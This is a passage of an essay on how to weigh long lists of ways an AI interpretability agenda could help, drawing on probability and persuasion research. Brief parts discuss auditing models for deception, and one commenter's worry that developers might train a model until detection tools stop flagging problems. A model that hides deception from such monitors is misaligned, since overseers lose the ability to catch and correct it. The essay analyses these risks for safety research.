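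The six routes are unlikely to be fully independent, since two are about prediction and two are about culture. One route, in which the field notices how little it understands, does seem different from the rest. It could work even if interpretability largely failed, because a serious attempt that didn't work would make the lack of understanding more obvious. But the discussion group ranked this route low, and if they were right, its independence adds little to the chance that at least one route works.

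Some of the thirteen are better described as steps towards other routes. Regulation and norm setting would mostly help by getting developers to audit their models and act on the results, but if the auditing tools don't work, a regulator has nothing useful to require. Using trustworthy AI systems to interpret stronger ones is also a step towards other routes. Nanda proposed it in case interpreting advanced systems turned out to be too hard or laborious, and if it succeeded, it would supply the tools that the other routes need. Anyone who counts regulation as a separate chance of success should leave its effect on auditing out of the estimate for auditing, to avoid counting the same benefit twice.

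The need for developers to act is easy to overlook because it is not part of the research. One commenter on Nanda's post doubted that developers would take warnings seriously without a clear-cut example of a workable plan to kill many people. The commenter also worried that a developer might respond to a warning by training the model until the tool stopped flagging problems, then release the model.

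When a route has several preconditions, the chance that it works is at most the chance that all of them hold. Auditing needs faithful explanations, tools that work on the strongest models, and developers who act on the findings. If each had a 50 per cent chance given that the ones before it held, all three would hold 12.5 per cent of the time. Adding more auditing proposals could not raise the combined chance above that, because they would all need the same three preconditions.

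Shah mentioned a different kind of shared precondition, that a model would become deceptive if nobody used the tools. If models don't become deceptive, auditing for deception and training against it both achieve nothing, but only because there was no deception to prevent. A funder would have wasted some money, which is a much smaller loss than finding that deceptive models exist and the tools can't detect them. It makes sense to estimate how robust a list is assuming the danger is real, and to estimate the chance of the danger separately.

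### Estimates that err together

Routes can be independent even when the estimates of their chances are all wrong in the same direction. Suppose one person estimates that each of twenty independent routes has a 3 per cent chance of working, which gives a 46 per cent chance that at least one works. If enthusiasm has inflated all her estimates and the true chance is 1 per cent each, the combined chance is 18 per cent. If she is too pessimistic and the true chance is 5 per cent each, it is 64 per cent.

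Using many estimates helps only if their errors are unrelated. Suppose each of the twenty estimates is typically wrong by 2 percentage points. If the errors are unrelated, some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel and the sum is typically wrong by about 9 points (2 × √20). If every estimate is wrong by 2 points in the same direction, the sum of 60 points is wrong by 40.

Asking several experts may not solve this if they share the same training and outlook. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of including the true height, but none of the ranges did. If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and made unrelated errors, the chance of all seven missing would have been less than 1 per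 cent (0.5⁷).

The remedy depends on which problem a list has. If the estimates are all wrong in the same direction, a second assessor with different sympathies can help, and so can a record of how often similar proposals have worked. Neither would help if the routes share a precondition, because more accurate estimates don't stop the routes from failing together when it isn't met. The agenda then needs a route that doesn't depend on that precondition, or research that makes the precondition more likely to be met.

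If the first five routes on the enthusiast's list all fail, a reader should lower the chances they assign to the rest. The routes may share a precondition, or the enthusiast may be too optimistic about everything, and these two problems can look alike from the outside.

### How people judge lists of possibilities

Few readers of a longlist do any of these calculations. They form an impression, and psychologists have found that the impression depends partly on how someone has divided up the possibilities.

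Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Other participants saw versions with three of the named branches missing. If they had allowed for the missing branches, they would have put those failures under "all other problems".

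Slovic and colleagues report that people who saw a shortened diagram moved only some of the omitted failures to "all other problems". The 93 students who saw the full diagram assigned 7.8 per cent of failures to that branch. The figure should have risen to 46.8 per cent for the 29 students who saw one shortened version and to 61.1 per cent for the 26 who saw the other, but it rose only to 14.0 and 22.7. Professional mechanics with about fifteen years' experience on average did a little better. The sixteen who saw a shortened diagram assigned 21.5 per cent to "all other problems", when the answers of thirteen who saw the full one implied 44.1.

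In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought that starting failures *from all causes* were less likely. This result matters most for long lists because it suggests that naming more ways for something to happen makes it seem more probable. A funder could think one agenda is more likely to help than another merely because its defenders listed more ways it could help.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) found that people underestimated the last branch mainly because some possibilities come to mind more easily than others. Ambiguous categories added to the error. The paper also varied how credible the cover story was, to test whether participants had trusted whoever drew the diagram to include everything important. Credibility did not explain the underestimate. If this is right, readers may have trouble thinking of routes that a list leaves out even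 when they don't trust its compiler.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was shown as two separate branches. Adding detail to the diagram without splitting a branch had only small effects. This suggests that dividing "auditing" into three items would raise its apparent importance more than describing it at greater length as one item.

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers a general explanation. In their theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. The judged probability is the support for a description, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, divided by the combined support for it and its alternative:

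judged probability = support for the description ÷ (support for the description + support for the alternative)

Suppose a reader assigns a support of 2 to the claim that an agenda "will help somehow" and 8 to the claim that it won't. The reader then judges its chance of helping to be 2 ÷ 10, or 20 per cent. Someone now splits "will help somehow" into four specific routes, each with a support of 1. The total support for helping rises to 4, and the judged chance rises to 4 ÷ 12, or 33 per cent, although the reader has learned nothing new about the agenda. Splitting the claim that it won't help would have the opposite effect.

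In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) found the effect among doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half gave probabilities for two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and the other half gave probabilities for the same list with three more diagnoses added. The first group gave "none of the above" an average of 50 per cent, while the second group gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69 per cent.

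In a second experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a patient who had had a heart attack, and each estimated the chance of only one of four outcomes, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, so the average estimates should have added up to 100 per cent, but they added up to 164. With only two outcomes, dying in hospital or surviving the stay, estimates from 149 medical students added up to 99 per cent. The inflation therefore seems to come from comparing one named possibility with several unnamed ones, and not simply from being asked about a possibility.

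If people who estimate routes one at a time inflate them by the same factor, an estimate of 3 per cent corresponds to a true chance of about 1.8 per cent. Twenty independent routes would then have a combined chance of 31 per cent instead of 46. The factor could easily be different for research agendas, because the four medical outcomes were mutually exclusive and routes are not. But in these examples the inflation matters less than the assumption of independence, which raised the combined chance from 10 per cent to 46.

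People can also err in the other direction. In Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people chose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a combination of several. Their choices suggested that they judged the probability of a combination to be closer to the probabilities of its parts than it was. They therefore underestimated the chance that at least one of several events would happen, and overestimated the chance that all of them would. For example, someone who draws seven times from a bag where one marble in ten is red, replacing the marble each time, has a 52 per cent chance of getting at least one red (1 − 0.9⁷), but the 10 per cent chance on each draw makes this seem less likely.

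A reader who skims a longlist of twenty weak routes and concludes that the agenda must be weak may be badly underestimating it, because the combined chance of success from weak independent routes grows faster than it seems to. If she instead scores each route and combines the scores as though the routes were independent, she will probably overestimate the agenda, since the scores tend to be too high and the routes probably share preconditions. If all twenty routes depend on the 10 per cent precondition, a skimmer's guess of 3 per cent is 7 points too low, while the 46 per cent calculated from the scores is 36 points too high.

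Scores can also mislead when people avoid very small numbers. Someone who never gives a route less than 1 per cent will give a hundred worthless routes, if they look independent, at least a 63 per cent chance of producing one or more successes. A critic can make the opposite error by dividing one route into many steps. If he never gives a step more than 90 per cent, he will give a twelve-step route no more than about 28 per cent, however easy the steps are.

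Redelmeier and colleagues advised doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail, and suggested that spelling out the alternatives to a favoured diagnosis might reduce overconfidence. For a research agenda, that would mean describing the ways it could fail as fully as the ways it could help. This should also expose preconditions that several routes share, because a failure such as "the explanations turn out not to be faithful" would be listed only once, even if it ruled out many routes.

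## Whether many weak arguments add up to a strong case

A reader can also treat the items on a longlist as arguments for supporting the agenda, and arguments combine differently from routes to impact. In 2013 Jonah Sinick, a mathematician and former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people should rely more on many independent weak arguments and less on a single strong one.

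### Sinick's case for weak arguments

Sinick's training had taught him to look for certainty. When he tried to decide whether reducing AI risk was a good cause for donors, he looked for one relatively strong argument for or against it, and his opinion swung whenever he learned something new. Some people he knew seemed to judge such questions better, since new evidence tended to confirm their views. They collected many weak arguments instead of relying on a single strong one, and took the side that these supported overall. Sinick came to think that, outside mathematics and the hard sciences, arguments that look strong are often much weaker than they appear.

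Sinick's main example was the claim that taking a degree in a quantitative subject raises people's earnings on average. He gave six arguments for it. Graduates in these subjects earn more. Outside medicine, law and management, the most obvious high-paying jobs are in finance and software, which need quantitative skills. A quantitative degree signals intelligence to employers. It gives students more chances to test their beliefs against reality, which should make them more capable in general. Conventional wisdom holds that such degrees raise earnings. Sinick's clever friends, who tend to enjoy attacking conventional wisdom, had never attacked this claim.

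Sinick then gave counterarguments to all six arguments. For example, people who choose these subjects might have earned more anyway, or harder courses might lower their grades and keep them out of medical school. He assumed that each counterargument had a 50 per cent chance of defeating its argument, independently of the others. The chance of all six arguments failing would then be only about 1.5 per cent (0.5⁶). He was around 90 per cent confident in the claim, but admitted that the counterarguments were not really independent, since the point about lower grades appeared twice.

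The arguments overlap more than that. He objected that the conventional wisdom probably comes from the correlation between degrees and earnings, which is his first argument. The argument about his friends also depends on the conventional wisdom. If those three succeed or fail together, and so do the two that share the point about grades, he has only three separate arguments, and all three fail at once 12.5 per cent of the time.

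His calculation also gives only the chance that at least one argument survives, and a weak argument that survives still gives only weak support. Likelihood ratios measure the combined support more directly. Six independent arguments can raise a probability from 50 to 90 per cent with a ratio of only about 1.44 each, because 1.44⁶ is about 9. Sinick was therefore right that weak arguments can add up to a conclusion worth acting on. But if the six overlap so much that they are equivalent to three independent arguments, the combined ratio is only about 3 and the probability rises only to about 75 per cent.

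One commenter said the post reminded him of smartphones, which he had derided for years because they had no single "killer app". He had overlooked how much many small apps could be worth together. The comparison is a good reason to take a list of small benefits seriously, but it doesn't show that weak evidence adds up to strong evidence.

### The objections and Sinick's replies

A commenter with the username Unnamed argued for relying on a few strong arguments instead. His first reason was that people engaged in motivated reasoning can easily think up weak arguments for the side they favour and dismiss weak arguments for the other side, but can't easily make an argument rigorous just by wanting it to be true.

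Sinick replied that he had meant people to list weak arguments on both sides and compare them, not to pick a position and collect support for it. If the stakes are high, they should also ask opponents to supply arguments. A counterargument only removes support for a claim, while an argument *against* the claim makes it less likely than it was to begin with. Sinick's own example had counterarguments, but he said he had found no arguments against the claim and nobody had offered any, which is what one would expect if the claim were true.

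Another reader was unconvinced because whether someone finds a weak argument for a position seems to depend more on whether she believes the position than on whether it is true. Sinick replied that one could test a claim by assuming it is true, deriving four to eight independent predictions about the world, and then checking them.

The advantage of this test is that failed predictions count against the claim. Suppose each prediction comes true 70 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 40 per cent of the time if it is false. Someone who starts at even odds, makes six predictions and gets four right should end up about 70 per cent confident in the claim. If she reported only the four successes, as in a list of arguments, readers who started at even odds would end up about 90 per cent confident. For a research agenda, one prediction might be that auditors who use its tools find flaws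 that other auditors miss.

Unnamed's second objection was that people hear arguments selectively even when they do not search for them. Someone surrounded by supporters of one party will hear many weak arguments for its policies and few against. He thought such a person would do better to ignore the number of arguments and compare each side's best argument.

He also warned that arguments for the same conclusion often have a common source. Many studies may support a claim from different angles, but if the same four researchers did nearly all of them, a doubt about those researchers affects most of the evidence. Similarly, someone who knows little about nutrition may read one book and come away with a dozen arguments for a low-carbohydrate diet.

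Sinick accepted that both of these were serious weaknesses, and recommended using the two approaches together. He had already given an example in which an investor is considering a start-up. The sector is growing, the investor's colleagues like it, the project itself looks good and impressive people are joining the field. A bubble could produce all four of these apparently separate reasons to invest, because it would draw in money and talent, and the excitement would influence the opinions of both the investor and the colleagues.

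Some made-up numbers show how much damage this can do. Suppose that without a bubble, each of the four signs appears for 60 per cent of good start-ups and 30 per cent of bad ones, independently. The likelihood ratio for each sign is 2, so all four together give a ratio of 16, and an investor who began at even odds should reach 94 per cent. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a bubble, in which every start-up shows all four signs, good or bad:

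P(four signs, good start-up) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.217

P(four signs, bad start-up) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.107

The ratio falls to about 2, and the investor should reach only 67 per cent. More favourable signs of the same kind lower the figure further. With eight, it drops to about 53 per cent, because eight in a row are so unlikely without a bubble that the investor should mostly conclude there is one. Research fields can have bubbles too. An agenda's popularity could explain why colleagues praise it, why talented people join it and why they keep thinking of new uses for it.

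Unnamed next objected that a list of points for and against hides the structure of the case. Suppose a plan has five conditions, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, and new evidence lowers one of them to 40 per cent. If any one condition is enough, the plan's chance of success stays above 99.9 per cent. If the plan needs all five, its chance falls from 33 per cent to 16. On a list, the new evidence would look like one weak point against the plan in either case. Sinick agreed, but thought it was often hard to tell which structure a case has, so people who build a single careful argument have less of an advantage here than it seems. That is a fair point about many questions, but people can usually work out at least some of the structure of a theory of impact by writing down the steps.

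Finally, Unnamed thought that the strongest few arguments would provide most of the evidence, because a small part of the effort often produces most of the results. It would take thirteen independent arguments with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 to match a single argument with a ratio of 10. Sinick replied mainly to a related worry, that nobody can keep track of so many arguments. He thought people could manage four to eight without much difficulty, and that this was often enough to do better than one relatively strong argument. But eight arguments with a ratio of 1.2 give a combined ratio of only 4.3, so his approach needs much stronger ones, or a question on which nobody has a strong argument. He later said that he had not switched to weak arguments in every case.

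### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, drew a similar distinction in a 2014 GiveWell post, *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, which lists Sinick's idea among several that overlap with his own. In *sequence thinking*, a person builds one model of a decision, makes a best guess at each question in it and accepts whatever follows. In *cluster thinking*, they look at the decision from several perspectives and weigh each one's recommendation by how much they trust that perspective. A perspective can be a detailed calculation or a rough observation, such as that similar plans have usually gone badly.

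Karnofsky's example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar for each and then applies discounts. The vaccination estimate loses half its value for overstated evidence and half again for doubts about the organisation, which leaves a quarter. The space estimate loses 95 per cent because the calculation is so speculative, and then a further 75, 80 and 95 per cent for other reasons, which leaves one part in 8,000. The space charity still comes out ahead if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher, which it could easily be if it counts everyone who might ever live in space.

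Given the same facts, a cluster thinker counts the space charity's huge estimate as one point in its favour, but gives it little weight because it is so uncertain. She also considers the vaccination charity's more reliable estimate, its better organisation, the opinion of experts and the record of similar charities. These lead her to prefer the vaccination charity, however large the other estimate is. Karnofsky says that cluster thinking "sandboxes" uncertain perspectives in this way. An uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another gets no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is ten times better.

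Karnofsky gives several reasons for the limit. One bad estimate or missing condition can make the result of a long chain of reasoning badly wrong. The economist Robin Hanson defended cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, with ten propositions, each of which he gave a probability of 50 to 80 per cent. Their product is between 0.1 and 11 per cent. If one of the probabilities should have been 1 in 100,000, the result is tens of thousands of times too high. Karnofsky also observes that successful forecasting systems combine several models and stop any one of them from dominating. If one model disagreed with the rest by a factor of ten billion, the most likely explanation would be a coding error.

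A cluster thinker limits the weight she gives to any uncertain perspective, so she loses most of its insight when it is correct. Karnofsky admits that he initially resisted ideas he later considered extremely important, because they looked like naive chains of logic. He recommends sequence thinking for generating and discussing ideas, and cluster thinking for the final choice between options.

A longlist only partly fits Karnofsky's description of cluster thinking. It has many parts, and the case doesn't depend on any one of them, but they all favour the agenda, whereas a cluster thinker also includes perspectives that recommend against the option. Nearly all the items are also short causal stories about how the research could help, which Karnofsky calls inside views. Cluster thinking would add outside views, such as how often similar agendas have produced the promised results and what researchers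 in other fields think of this one.

People who use Karnofsky's terms sometimes miss this difference. In a later online discussion, one person said that others kept dismissing a policy or technical success as worthless without some further, harder success. He thought the first success could still matter a great deal in another way, and called this cluster thinking. Someone replied that this was just another causal story, which a sequence thinker could add to her model. The reply seems right to me if "cluster thinking" keeps Karnofsky's meaning, and it also applies to longlists.

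Limiting the weight of uncertain perspectives also protects less against a long list than against a single large estimate. Twenty speculative routes may have a large combined weight even if each gets a small one. Someone who wants to follow Karnofsky should limit the weight of the whole group when the same mistake could affect every route in it. They should also read Nanda's list alongside Segerie's reply, because the two together are closer to a cluster than either is alone.

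### Four rules for combining arguments

In *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments*, Ronny Fernandez claims that people judge a position by the average quality of the arguments for it, rather than by their sum or by the best one. Someone who gives fifty passable arguments instead of one very good one will therefore impress few people, although Fernandez thinks people should be impressed. He worried that if concern about AI risk became a popular movement, the average argument for it would get worse, and its opponents might seem more reasonable even if the best arguments were as good as ever. He later added that people probably judge by the worst argument, or by the best if they like the speaker.

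A commenter explained when each rule makes sense. Summing is ideal when the arguments are independent and nobody has filtered them. Taking the maximum is useful when most of what one hears is noise and the arguments may be correlated in ways that are hard to see. The commenter uses averaging when a stranger is trying to persuade him, because it is an easy way to judge the person making the arguments, though a poor way to judge the arguments themselves. He saw no legitimate use for taking the minimum.

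The rules for combining arguments can give very different results. Suppose a list has one strong argument with a likelihood ratio of 10 and nine weak ones with a ratio of 1.2 each, and the reader begins at even odds. "Summing" means multiplying the ratios, which is the same as adding their logarithms, and averaging means taking their geometric mean.

| Rule | Strong argument alone | Nine weak arguments alone | All ten |
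|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Maximum | 91% | 55% | 91% |
| Average | 91% | 55% | 60% |
| Minimum | 91% | 55% | 55% |

If the arguments are independent and the compiler has reported them fairly, summing is correct and the reader should reach 98 per cent. Taking the maximum gives a slightly low estimate when the strong argument is included, but a far too low one for the nine weak arguments alone, which together support 84 per cent. If the nine weak arguments all restate a single point, the ten have a combined ratio of 12 (10 × 1.2), or 92 per cent, so the maximum is almost exactly right and the sum is too high.

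Averaging is harder to defend, because it lets nine arguments in favour of a claim lower the reader's confidence from 91 per cent to 60. If she can check the strong argument herself, the compiler's judgement hardly matters. Otherwise, a drop could be reasonable if the weak arguments suggest that the compiler has poor judgement. But to end up at 60 per cent, she would have to cut the strong argument's ratio from 10 to 1.5 and give the weak ones no weight of their own. If she cut it only to 5, she would still be at 83 per cent.

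The minimum is useful for judging a single route that needs several steps, because the route can't be more likely to work than its least likely step. A critic who attacks that step is therefore making a good objection. Dismissing a whole list of routes by attacking the weakest one is a mistake, because it assumes that every route has to work when one would be enough.

One reader of Fernandez's post had seen the same pattern when explaining why he expected advanced AI soon. He would give his reasons in order of importance, and as soon as he reached a dubious one, people would make the whole discussion about it. He suspected he would have been more persuasive if he had stopped after two. Someone else suggested that people find it easier to comment on a doubtful claim than to say they agree with the others. Another proposed that listeners do add arguments up, but stop listening once the speaker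 no longer seems plausible. Both explanations fit the anecdote about as well as averaging does, so telling the three apart requires experiments.

### What readers find persuasive

In a 1984 experiment by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, as Catapano describes it, undergraduates read an editorial that supported a campus policy with either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak. *論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, a Japanese summary of the study, identifies the policy as a graduation exam. To vary how much the issue mattered to the students, Petty and Cacioppo told some that the exam would begin the next year and others that it would begin in ten years. The students then rated the proposal on nine-point scales, such as good to bad and wise to foolish.

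Among students whom the exam would not affect, nine arguments were more persuasive than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) cites this as support for the idea that people who are not thinking hard use a message's length as a sign of its strength. Among students who expected to sit the exam, nine strong arguments were more persuasive than three, but nine weak ones were less persuasive than three.

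Other results are less consistent. In an earlier experiment by Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, highly involved readers changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, which fits the later finding if the arguments were good. But a follow-up, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, found no significant effect of either number or involvement. It compared three arguments with nine and made some students more involved by letting them vote on their own exam questions. The arguments were of moderate quality, which might explain why the number made no difference to involved students, but nine should still have persuaded uninvolved students more than three. The follow-up suggests that mentioning an exam may have made everyone read carefully.

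Petty and Cacioppo's messages were either all strong or all weak, while a longlist usually mixes the two. Obermaier and Koch tested mixtures in four experiments, each with a different topic. They measured support on a five-point scale:

| Topic | Participants analysed | Strong argument alone | Strong plus "weak" arguments | Strong plus moderate arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renovating a cultural centre | 153 | 3.88 | 4.22 | not tested |
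| Moving a railway line | 172 | 3.75 | 3.47 | not tested |
| Renovating a swimming pool | 118 | 4.32 | 4.04 | not tested |
| An annual health check | 123 | 3.56 | 3.11 | 4.07 |

The first two results conflicted. Obermaier and Koch noticed that participants had rated the supposedly weak arguments for the cultural centre, such as an extra window, slightly above the middle of the scale. They concluded that moderate arguments add to a strong one, while clearly weak arguments dilute it. They formed this explanation after seeing the data, but then tested it with the health check, and the results supported both parts. The three weak arguments in that test were very weak, such as that the check-up would offer a chance to get out of one's daily routine.

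These experiments support Fernandez's claim only in part. If people simply averaged the arguments, adding moderate ones to a strong one would also make the case less persuasive, but it made the case more persuasive. The experiments also had limits that matter for longlists. The weak arguments always came first, and no message had more than five arguments. Participants also had little stake in the topics, whereas Nanda's readers mostly know the subject and care about it.

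Extra arguments may also fail to help because they make a source seem more biased as well as more expert, as they did in Catapano's experiments. When Catapano asked 249 people whether a low or a high number of arguments would be more persuasive, 59 per cent chose the high number. But in the experiment with restaurant reviews, participants said on average that about 3.3 reviews by the same person would seem too many. *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper*, the 2025 journal article on this research, adds that many arguments can clearly help or clearly hurt, depending on whether readers care more about the source's expertise or about whether it is trying to persuade them.

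Whether anyone asked for the reasons may also matter. In *The lady doth protest too much!*, Pulapura, Rohde and Lai showed 60 people text-message conversations in which someone mentioned an action and gave either four reasons for it or none. When the action was ordinary, the reasons led participants to infer that the speaker expected disapproval and, on balance, did not make them think the listener would see the action more favourably. When the action was unusual and the listener had asked for an explanation, the reasons did help. Four reasons never made the action look worse than none did, although the researchers' model had predicted that they could. A long list might therefore help an agenda more when a funder has asked for it than when the agenda's defenders volunteer it.

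None of these experiments measured whether participants reached the right conclusion. The term "weak argument" is also ambiguous in this research. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* found that the studies by Petty, Cacioppo and their associates had mixed up an argument's strength with its valence, which is roughly how desirable the consequence is, under the term "argument quality". Obermaier and Koch deliberately chose weak arguments that described less desirable consequences. For example, participants could fully believe that the swimming pool would get two more changing cubicles and still see this as only a small benefit.

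Adding a small benefit to a project should not make it worse if the cost stays the same. A pool with a cleaner heating system and two extra cubicles is better than one with the heating system alone. Participants who supported the longer plan less therefore misjudged its value, unless they inferred something else from the list. They may have, because both versions of the article estimated the cost at 240,000 euros, so readers of the longer one could reasonably suspect that some of the heating money was going to cubicles and scratched tiles.

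The same test works for a long list of theories of impact. Suppose a reader thinks less of interpretability because the list includes a weak item about regulation. If the item shows that the compiler can't judge theories of impact, she should trust his estimates less and check the promising theories herself. If it shows that researchers will spend time on regulation that they could have spent on auditing, that is a real drawback. If it shows neither, she should value interpretability as much as she did before reading the item.

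Obermaier and Koch advise people who want to persuade others to leave out clearly weak arguments. Someone who follows this advice when listing theories of impact will probably win more support, but if the list contains three good theories, readers can't tell whether the writer considered only those three or discarded seventeen others.

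## What a motivated search for reasons does to a list

In a motivated search, the researcher's wish to find her agenda valuable can distort every step. She looks for ways the agenda could help but not for ways it could fail, may judge weak theories too leniently, and stops when the list looks convincing, whether or not she has checked it. A reader who knew how many candidate theories she had discarded could estimate how much of the published list was padding.

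### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the researcher thinks of 100 candidate routes. Five are real, meaning the research could help in that way, and 95 are spurious. Her plausibility check passes 80 per cent of the real routes and 20 per cent of the spurious ones. Her final list has 23 items, 4 real and 19 spurious, and she can't tell them apart because they all passed the same check.

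She then thinks of another 100 candidates, all spurious. Twenty pass, so the list grows to 43 items, but it still has only 4 real ones, and the agenda's value hasn't changed. The table compares these lists with those she would get for a worthless agenda.

| Candidates considered | Real candidates | Items on the list | Real items | Share of items that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 23 | 4 | 17% |
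| 200 | 5 | 43 | 4 | 9% |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 200 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0% |

She gets a much longer list from 200 candidates for the worthless agenda than from 100 candidates for the valuable one, so length here mostly reflects how long she searched. A reader who learns that she searched twice as long should trust each item about half as much, but has no reason to think less of the agenda.

If she is determined to list twenty items, she will have to consider about 87 candidates for the valuable agenda and about 100 for the worthless one, but readers will see twenty items either way.

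A list's length is better evidence of an agenda's value when the check is strict. If only 2 per cent of spurious candidates pass, 100 candidates yield about 6 items for the valuable agenda and 2 for the worthless one. If enthusiasm makes her more lenient and 40 per cent pass, the valuable agenda gets 42 items, nearly as many as she got by doubling the search. So readers need to know how many candidates she considered and how strictly she checked them.

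### How much a long list proves

Suppose a reader gives an agenda a 20 per cent chance of being valuable, and then learns that its defenders have listed ten plausible routes. If 95 per cent of valuable agendas and 80 per cent of worthless ones could produce such a list, the new probability is:

(0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.80) ≈ 0.23

Now suppose the defenders instead predicted a specific experimental result before anyone had looked for it, and the result appeared. If this happens for 30 per cent of valuable agendas and 3 per cent of worthless ones, the probability rises much further:

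(0.2 × 0.30) ÷ (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.03) ≈ 0.71

These percentages are also illustrative. The successful prediction is much stronger evidence because worthless agendas rarely produce one, even though most valuable agendas don't either.

With the same numbers, failing to find ten routes would lower the probability that an agenda is valuable more than a failed prediction would. Only 5 per cent of valuable agendas would fail to produce the list, compared with 20 per cent of worthless ones, so the probability would drop from 20 per cent to about 6. A failed prediction would lower it only to about 15. Struggling to reach ten is therefore a reason for a researcher to worry, but reaching ten easily is little reassurance.

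The blogger dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, defends the small rise from 20 to 23 per cent. As Kunda's work also suggested, even a clever person can't make a convincing case for every false claim, so a convincing case is slight evidence that the claim is true. That evidence is weaker still for people who are easily convinced by false arguments.

### When one option seems best for everything

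*Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, an essay Gregory Lewis wrote for effective altruists in 2016, describes how motivated search looks to an observer. In Lewis's example, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor says she is mainly interested in human welfare, and Oliver replies that donating to the opera is best for that too.

Lewis first asks how often the best option for one aim should also be the best for another. If the aims are unrelated, the best of 100 options for the arts has a 1 per cent chance of also being the best for welfare. If they are perfectly correlated, it is certain to be. Most pairs of aims fall in between, so what is good for one tends to be good for the other, which Lewis calls *weak convergence*.

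Even with weak convergence, the option that is best by one standard is seldom best by another. Lewis points out that the fastest servers in tennis are not the best players. One reason is that the best options often involve trade-offs. Fit people tend to be better at both running and throwing, but elite athletes train for one at the expense of the other. The other reason is chance, since only one option is best for the arts while many are very good, and one of those will probably have enough other advantages to be best for welfare.

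Suppose the scores for the arts and for welfare both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5. On average, the best of 100 options for the arts would score higher on welfare than about 89 per cent of options, but it would be only half as far above the average welfare score as the best option for welfare. Lewis accepts that one option is more likely to be best on both measures if there are few options, if the measures are closely correlated, or if a few options are far better than the rest.

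His second point is that someone who becomes convinced that the far future matters most should usually reconsider where she gives money and what work she does. If she instead finds new reasons to keep doing the same things, the match between her old choice and her new beliefs is suspicious. One of his examples is people who accept the importance of the far future and still conclude that animal welfare charities are the best ones to support.

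According to Lewis, they tend to say that helping animals has some benefit for the far future, add that direct work on the far future is very speculative, and stop there. He suspects *motivated stopping*, because the far-future benefits of helping animals are also speculative, and nobody has shown that they are less so or that helping animals is the best indirect way to improve the future. If far-future effects were the main benefit, people should also choose the animal projects with the largest far-future benefits, but they usually recommend the same projects as before.

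Lewis cautions that Oliver could be biased and still be right. Eleanor should discount his arguments somewhat, as she would discount a religious apologist's account of the evidence for God. But she should usually keep talking to him, because she might be wrong about his bias and his reasons might still teach her something. Oliver could also easily accuse her of bias in return. Lewis admits that he had made the same kind of argument for charities that fight global poverty.

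Most importantly for longlists, he thinks it is much less suspicious to call something *good* on many counts than *best* on all of them. He would doubt someone who said a vegan diet was best for animals, the environment, health and taste, but not someone who said it was best for animals, generally better for the environment and health, and worse for taste.

People who list many theories of impact usually claim only that an agenda could help on each route. Nanda, for example, suggested that interpretability could help with auditing, regulation and many other things, but didn't say that it was the best method for each. So Segerie's repeated complaint that interpretability is not the most direct way is compatible with Nanda's list. An agenda can even be the best overall without being the best on any route. One that scores 60 out of 100 on each of five routes totals 300, while a specialised one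 that scores 100 on one route and 20 on each of the other four totals only 180.

### Replies to Lewis

In a comment on the essay, the head of Giving What We Can, an organisation for people who pledge part of their income to charity, offered another explanation for some suspicious arguments. People who work on a cause are often asked to present the best case for it. She was uncertain which cause was most effective, but others assumed she favoured global poverty and invited her to defend it on a panel. She ended up defending a different cause there, and argued against that cause in a separate talk. Her audience could easily have mistaken the arguments she was assigned to make for rationalisations of her own views. She also thought that people who keep defending one view may come to believe it more than they should.

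Another commenter on *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* questioned the vegan example, pointing out that one vegan diet could be best for the environment and another best for taste. Lewis partly agreed, but replied that vegan diets are a minority of possible diets, so it would be surprising if the best diet on each of many counts were vegan. The same reply applies to a broad research agenda. "Interpretability" includes many projects, and the one that would help regulators may not be the one that would catch a deceptive model, so a researcher with time for only one can't claim the benefits of both.

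A third commenter half-remembered a blog post which argued that several advantages of veganism have one cause. Animals spend much of the energy in their feed on moving and thinking, and they evolved to avoid being eaten. Farming them therefore takes more land and water than farming plants, causes more emissions and makes them suffer. If this is right, it is no coincidence that a vegan diet has all these advantages, although the argument doesn't cover health or taste.

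A defender of interpretability could say something similar, since understanding how a model works would be useful for many things. That makes the length of the list less suspicious, but it also makes the list less robust. If twenty routes all depend on researchers coming to understand models, they all fail if researchers don't. A defender who explains the number of routes by this common cause can't then treat the routes as independent when calculating the chance that at least one works.

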